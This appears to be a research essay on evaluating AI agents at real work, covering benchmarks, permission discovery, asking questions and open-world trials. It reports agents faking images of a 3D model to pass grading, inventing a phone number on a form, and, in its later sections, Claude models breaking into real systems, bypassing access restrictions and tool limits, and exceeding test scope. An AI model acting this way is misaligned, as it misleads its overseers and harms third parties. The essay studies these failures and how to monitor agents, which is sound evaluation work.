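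The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. That figure is weak evidence of whether agents could discover the standard, since many of them broke explicit instructions. Some delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. About 36 percent of submissions were incomplete, and 18 percent had problems such as corrupted or empty files. The most common fault was poor quality, at 46 percent, but even then the agent may have known what was wrong and lacked the skill to fix it.

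Scores have since risen a great deal. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported in July that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Agents now often meet a professional standard that nobody has written out for them, although they may have learned it in training rather than inferred it from the brief.

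Some of the improvement came from the test setup rather than from better models. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the benchmark, says this arrangement turned extra spending into better work. Fable 5 also had a higher spending limit, $150 per project compared with $50 for the other models.

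The center also found that AI couldn't replace the human evaluators. 新智元 reports that an automated grader tuned on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost 3 and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. An AI critic can evidently find enough faults to improve the work even if it can't reliably judge when the work is acceptable.

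GDPval, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, also has experts compare a model's work with a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues describe its results as close to human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Both benchmarks used expert comparison at about the same time, so the difference between near parity on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the work itself. The Remote Labor Index consists of whole projects, many involving video, audio or 3D files. The agent isn't given the full professional standard in either benchmark, but it can guess that standard more easily when the task is smaller and more familiar.

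The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, where it knew exactly what it expected from employees. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the rubric's points on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A later test, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covered six models, including those two newer ones, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. An agent can evidently earn most of a rubric's points and still produce work that its employer wouldn't accept.

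### Problems that the client hasn't noticed

In tax work, an agent may have to work out both what needs doing and how well it must be done. Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, produced DAYJOB: Tax, which has 50 professional assignments, with 1,789 files in total, covering individual returns, partnerships, estates and international tax. Agents must investigate the client's records and identify issues that the client may have overlooked. For instance, a client might ask for an ordinary tax return without mentioning a foreign account that appears in one bank statement. A competent adviser would still deal with the account.

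An attempt passes if it meets at least 95 percent of the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first, passing 10.8 percent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8 percent. As with WideSearch's perfect tables, the strict threshold makes these numbers hard to interpret, because an agent that always met 90 percent of the rubric would score zero. Surge AI's ranking also doesn't distinguish agents that overlooked an issue from those that noticed it and handled it badly.

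Agents don't always score this low when they have to discover the work. Surge's healthcare benchmark also requires them to figure out what needs to be done, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48.3 percent on it. Tax may be harder, or the rubrics may be stricter. A company that sells data benefits from benchmarks that expose weaknesses its data could fix, so independent tests would be valuable.

DAYJOB: Tax can test discovery only if the agent can't see the rubric, which lists the issues it is supposed to find. The grader, however, starts with the issues that the rubric's author has already identified. An agent that found another genuine issue would presumably get no credit for it, much as reporting a bridge closure missing from the county clerk's key would count as a mistake. The rubric is therefore less open than Forage's mathematics task, where the Evaluator invented its own checks, but it is harder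 for the agent to influence.

### Finding out what is permitted

An agent can produce exactly what the user asked for and still do unacceptable work if it had no authority to do it. Xu and colleagues include authorization in work openness, which is how much an agent must discover for itself. At the low end, the request includes everything relevant, as when a model answers questions about a supplied passage. In more open work, the agent must find the right files or applications, and then learn what other people have changed. It may also have to find out which actions it is authorized to take.

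In one example, a customer of a simulated bank asks the agent to unlock a payment card, but the correct result is a card that is still locked. The request sounds like a closed-world task with an obvious final state, but the agent must look up the bank's policy and check the card's status, which shows a security hold. The policy forbids the agent from unlocking the card and requires it to offer to refer the case to the security team. An agent that treated the customer's request as the full criterion would therefore fail.

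EntCollabBench simulates a company where the instructions state only the business goal and each agent can use only its own department's tools. The agent has to work out which department is responsible for each step and hand that step over. The software enforces these limits, but in other settings an agent may be technically able to open a file it has no permission to read. Xu and colleagues therefore treat permission to open a workbook as something the agent must establish before reading it.

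Gaps in rules about permission raise the same question as gaps in a database. An agent can treat an unlisted action as allowed if a company's handbook lists every forbidden action, and as forbidden if the handbook lists every permitted one. Most handbooks probably do neither, so an action's absence doesn't show whether it is allowed. An agent that assumes whatever lets it finish the task has changed the limits of its permission to suit itself.

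Approval can also determine when the work ends. Xu and colleagues call this second dimension work persistence, meaning how long the agent remains responsible after delivering a result. On SWE-bench, the agent's work ends when it submits a patch. In a real project, it continues until a maintainer merges the patch, often after several rounds of changes. METR's maintainers applied the standard of a real project, but the agents worked under the benchmark's rules and could not respond to the reviews.

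### When should an agent ask?

An agent unsure of the standard should ask, but many evaluations make this impossible or penalize it. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with the client, and WideSearch counted a request to narrow the question as a failure. Low scores on such tests partly reflect a restriction that an employee or freelancer wouldn't usually face.

Experiments that vary how much an agent knows give a rough upper limit on how much good answers could help. GPT-5 scored 17.5 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro without the detailed requirements. Answers that restored all of them might recover up to that much, though narrow tests may account for part of the loss. The verified routes in BABA-Bench helped agents even more. These agents received the information without having to ask. An agent that has to ask must notice what is missing, ask someone who knows, and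 use the answer correctly.

A benchmark can measure the gain from asking by running the same tasks with a full request, with a shortened request, and with a shortened request plus someone to answer questions:

share of the loss recovered = (score with questions − score without) / (score with full request − score without)

If questions raised GPT-5's score from 8.4 to 20 percent, for example, they would recover 11.6 of the 17.5 points, or about 66 percent.

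Questions also take up the time of whoever answers them. If *q* is the chance that an answer prevents a mistake, *L* is the time needed to repair the mistake and *c* is the time needed to answer, a question is worth asking when:

*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a maintainer needs two minutes to answer a question, and a useful answer saves the 26 minutes of repairs that METR estimated for a patch that had passed the tests. The question is worth asking if it has more than about an 8 percent chance of being useful (2/26). If an agent asks ten questions and one is useful, answering them takes 20 minutes and saves 26. If only one of fifteen is useful, answering them takes 30 minutes, four more than the repairs would have taken. Few of the requirements that patches missed in METR's study justified a question anyway, because the agent could have learned them from the project's existing files.

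Models sometimes ask questions when they already have enough information, as most of those tested on ClosureBench did. A benchmark in which every request is missing something would not detect this habit, because an agent that always asks would do well on it. Xu and colleagues describe TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace where some tasks can't proceed without information from a coworker. To measure how often agents ask unnecessarily, such a test also needs tasks where the agent already has everything it needs, and a count of the questions it asks on them.

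Asking works better for some parts of the boundary than for others. A client can usually say whether a report should be two pages or twenty, but probably doesn't know how many complaints about a product exist. The bank's customer can't give the agent permission to ignore a security hold, so the agent must ask someone with that authority. Even a maintainer may be unable to state the full standard before seeing the patch.

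The tax client's case is harder, because an agent that hasn't noticed the foreign account has no reason to ask about it. The agent could ask whether it should know anything else, but a client who has overlooked the account would probably say no.

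## What do evaluations in real settings add?

Tests in real settings show how agents cope with live services, people and unwritten expectations. In one test, an agent published an iPhone app almost without help. In another, agents did all the engineering for two AI research projects but wrote papers that experts firmly rejected. There have been too few of these tests to show how often agents succeed. They can also cause harm, because agents have taken unauthorized actions on real websites.

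### Why benchmarks can mislead in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues define an open-world evaluation as a long trial in a real setting, with only a few tasks, some human help and a verdict based mainly on reading the agent's logs. Some benchmarks nearly fit this definition. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, has long tasks and expert graders, but the graders assess the finished work, not how the agent produced it.

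Evaluators can read the logs of ordinary benchmarks too, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues did for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. But if they find a fault in a benchmark, they have to release a new version and retest the older models. In an open-world evaluation, they can find many faults in a practice run and correct them before the real one.

A benchmark score can overstate how well an agent does real work, because developers can train agents on similar tasks and a controlled environment leaves out most surprises. It can also understate an agent's ability. An agent may fail a web task only because the site shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. Benchmarks also have to spread their budget over many tasks. The project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, and spending that much on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost about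 $10 million.

With only one task, evaluators can afford to spend a lot on it, and a person can step in to solve a CAPTCHA. The result is therefore closer to the best an agent can do than to what it does on average, which makes it a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get today. Kapoor and colleagues want such results mainly as an early warning, since something that now takes $1,000 and a little help may soon be cheap and routine.

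### A compiler, a web framework and a shop

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used agents to build the compiler, a program that turns the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and it passed a large share of the standard tests. The agents had more trouble with complicated optimizations and with subtle departures from the language's specification.

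Users then complained that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", usually the first program a beginner writes, without extra setup. This doesn't contradict the success with Linux, because the agents' goal didn't include making the compiler work smoothly for strangers. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the project because its creators never specified what it was measuring. It was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but less so as a test of whether they can produce usable software.

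An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, for about $1,100. According to the announcement, the new version covered 94 percent of Next.js. Later analyses found persistent security weaknesses, which a percentage like this can easily miss. If it is calculated from a list of features, an unsafe feature can still count as covered.

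Running a shop has no defined end point. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent run a small automated store in Anthropic's office, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, but journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still persuaded the agent to give everything away. A benchmark with cooperative simulated customers would probably not have revealed that weakness.

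### Publishing an iPhone app

For the first CRUX experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing than the programming. The agent had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy on a public web page, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's forms and respond to any objections from Apple's reviewers.

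The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that supports long tasks. It had its own Mac virtual machine and accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team also did two practice runs that did not involve Apple's submission process.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to approve it. The experiment cost about $1,000. About $25 of that went on development and submission, and most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent began using helper agents and shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

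The agent made two notable mistakes. It couldn't find login details that the team had already given it and had to ask for help, which was the one avoidable intervention. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, but the published version has a sound switch that doesn't work, and one of its store screenshots has obvious formatting errors.

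The agent worked in an open-world setting, but much of its task was fixed in advance. The team told it that success meant publication, and Apple would tell it whether it had succeeded. The agent had to work out what Apple required, but it didn't have to decide how good the app should be. If the goal had been an app that people enjoy using, a broken sound switch would have mattered, and the experiment didn't test whether the agent would have noticed it. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the agent never had to respond to any.

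### Research questions without a known answer

CRUX's second study was far more open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the main question of a finished paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors then review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

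The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers, but conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first, Personas, is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's internal weights. The second, TabPFN, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

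Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a helper agent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agents knew the question and the general criteria for a good paper, but had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question and how much evidence was enough.

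The authors rejected both papers. Personas got 2 ("Reject") on the conference's six-point scale, and TabPFN got 1 ("Strong Reject"). The Personas agent picked its five personality traits by hand. It also trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make the training look more effective than it was. The TabPFN agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example".

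The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing folder and fixed it. Nine of the eleven coauthors who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Both reviewers also praised the literature searches and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

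From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the agents failed:

- They showed poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs, and relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course in the more than 100 hours that remained.
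- They managed their resources badly, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without a review.

### Did the agents misjudge what a finished study requires?

They did, but not in the way denominator blindness would predict. An agent with that problem thinks it has finished, but these agents had plenty of evidence that they hadn't. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. At the original deadline, they handed in drafts with reports that gave the verdict as "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues then gave them another day, but the verdict was still a rejection.

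The agents underestimated how much their papers still needed to improve. Their reviewer mostly chose "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

They were worse at telling which faults mattered. Their reviewer noticed many of the problems the experts later raised, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as similarly important. The list was therefore not enough for the agents to work out what a better study would look like.

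Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the AI reviewer understood the standard, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. A simple check would be to have it also review the original authors' papers, mixed in with other good and bad submissions.

Stopping with money left may not have made much difference. Kirgis and colleagues think that extra time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. The Personas agent made the more damaging decision near the beginning. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration, but its first method gave some encouraging results, and it dropped the alternatives after five hours. An evaluator who scored only the final decision to stop would miss this earlier one.

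The design may also have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failed attempts as evidence that the alarm was impossible. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they couldn't answer the question.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent also failed to make a new contribution, but it found and used data that had changed in the real world, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. It also managed its budget badly, but by spending too fast rather than stopping early. It used all $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. The rerun can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would also have stopped early, because the harness restarted it whenever it stopped with time and money left.

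### How much can a few runs show?

A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. The app experiment showed that an agent could get through Apple's process, which is why the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result. But an agent that succeeds only one time in ten could have produced the same result on its only attempt.

Failures are harder to interpret. Before the research experiments, twelve coauthors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30 percent. If that estimate were correct and the two runs were independent, both would fail 49 percent of the time (0.7² = 0.49), so two rejections are hardly any evidence against it. It would take nine rejections in a row to bring the probability below 5 percent (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04).

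The logs contain information that a count leaves out, such as why an agent failed. An agent that failed because of a passing fault in its software may well succeed on the next attempt. There is more reason to expect another failure if the agent dropped good ideas after one small experiment and other runs show the same habit. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar problems in two practice runs and in the Codex run, so their conclusion is based on more than just two scores.

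The study also depends on its coauthors' interpretation, and they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixed on an early idea. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. These biases could explain a somewhat harsh score, but probably not a paper that breaks the page limit or draws a general conclusion from a few failed attempts.

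A larger study can reduce the dependence on a few cases. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 100 research tasks and sorts the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge labels the runs, and the researchers compared its labels with human experts' labels on 50 runs. This gives a much better idea of which failures are common, provided the judge is about as accurate on the unchecked runs.

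Open-world evaluations are particularly bad for comparing models. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. In the research study, the switch from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol also changed the harness, so either the model or the harness could have caused any difference. Benchmarks are better for ranking models, and a trial with one or two runs can at most show that a ranking leaves something out.

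The results also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, among others, on more papers. CRUX aimed to publish a new experiment every month or two, but no third one seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Newer figures exist for shorter work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Such short tasks leave an agent much less to decide than a study that took its authors months.

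### Human help and changing conditions

Human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. People intervened five times in the app experiment, but Kapoor and colleagues excluded four of these interventions because Apple's rules or their own setup made them necessary. For example, the agent couldn't approve Apple's two-step login, and someone had to restart OpenClaw after a crash. These exclusions seem fair, but a company that wanted to publish apps without any staff would count all five.

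Even the avoidable intervention is hard to classify. A team member suggested that the agent reuse the login details it already had. The agent looked for them briefly, then found another key that let it keep checking the app's status. The best remedy is to decide beforehand which kinds of help are allowed and to record every instance so that readers can count for themselves.

When an agent fails despite receiving help, the help makes the negative result more convincing. In the research study, the team gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable, but both papers still failed. A software fault, however, hindered the agents. It interrupted the TabPFN agent 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and the agents lost some of their accumulated context with each restart. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because the agent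 with fewer interruptions failed in much the same way.

Another objection is that real settings change. Apple can change its rules, and an agent that repeats the app task next year may find the first agent's published logs online. If it does better, nobody will know how much of the improvement came from the model. Using unpublished papers prevents leaked answers, but only until each paper is released. The Personas paper is already public. A new unpublished paper could replace it but may be easier or harder, so scores from different years won't be strictly comparable.

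### What log readers miss

The log of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than anyone can read closely. In the app experiment, the team didn't notice the invented phone number until a later round of review. Publishing the logs lets other people look for what the first readers missed, but Kirgis and colleagues had to withhold the detailed logs for the paper that was still private.

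*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have been online.

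The first scan covered 141,000 transcripts, but that collection was incomplete. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found another set from runs with internet access, and it contained a fourth incident. However careful the first scan was, it could not have found this incident, because it didn't include that transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show how often the search misses one. A search that catches only 70 percent of incidents would still find all four about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so the search might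 be worse at finding incidents of a different kind.

### When a test affects real people

Reading a log afterwards can't undo what the agent did. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
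- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless stopped giving Claude live web access in its internal evaluations.

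A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and affected real people and organizations. The institute has since stopped leaving the internet connected. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary use.

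That task was closed-world because the agent knew exactly what it had to retrieve. In an open setting, even a task like that can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test.

Cutting off the internet prevents most of this harm, but it also removes much of what makes the setting real. For example, an evaluation can't test whether an agent could get an app approved if the agent can't reach Apple. Kapoor and colleagues took a middle course by keeping their practice runs away from Apple's submission process and requiring the agent to get human approval before the app went live. These precautions didn't stop the agent from submitting an invented phone number, because nobody checked the form before the agent sent it.

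After finding the number, the evaluators planned to monitor agents more actively in later experiments. They suggest that a second agent could watch the first and flag problems as they occur, but a flag may come too late if the first agent has already sent a form or an email. Requiring approval before every such action would be safer, but it would add human interventions, and the evaluators would learn less about what the agent does when nobody is checking.
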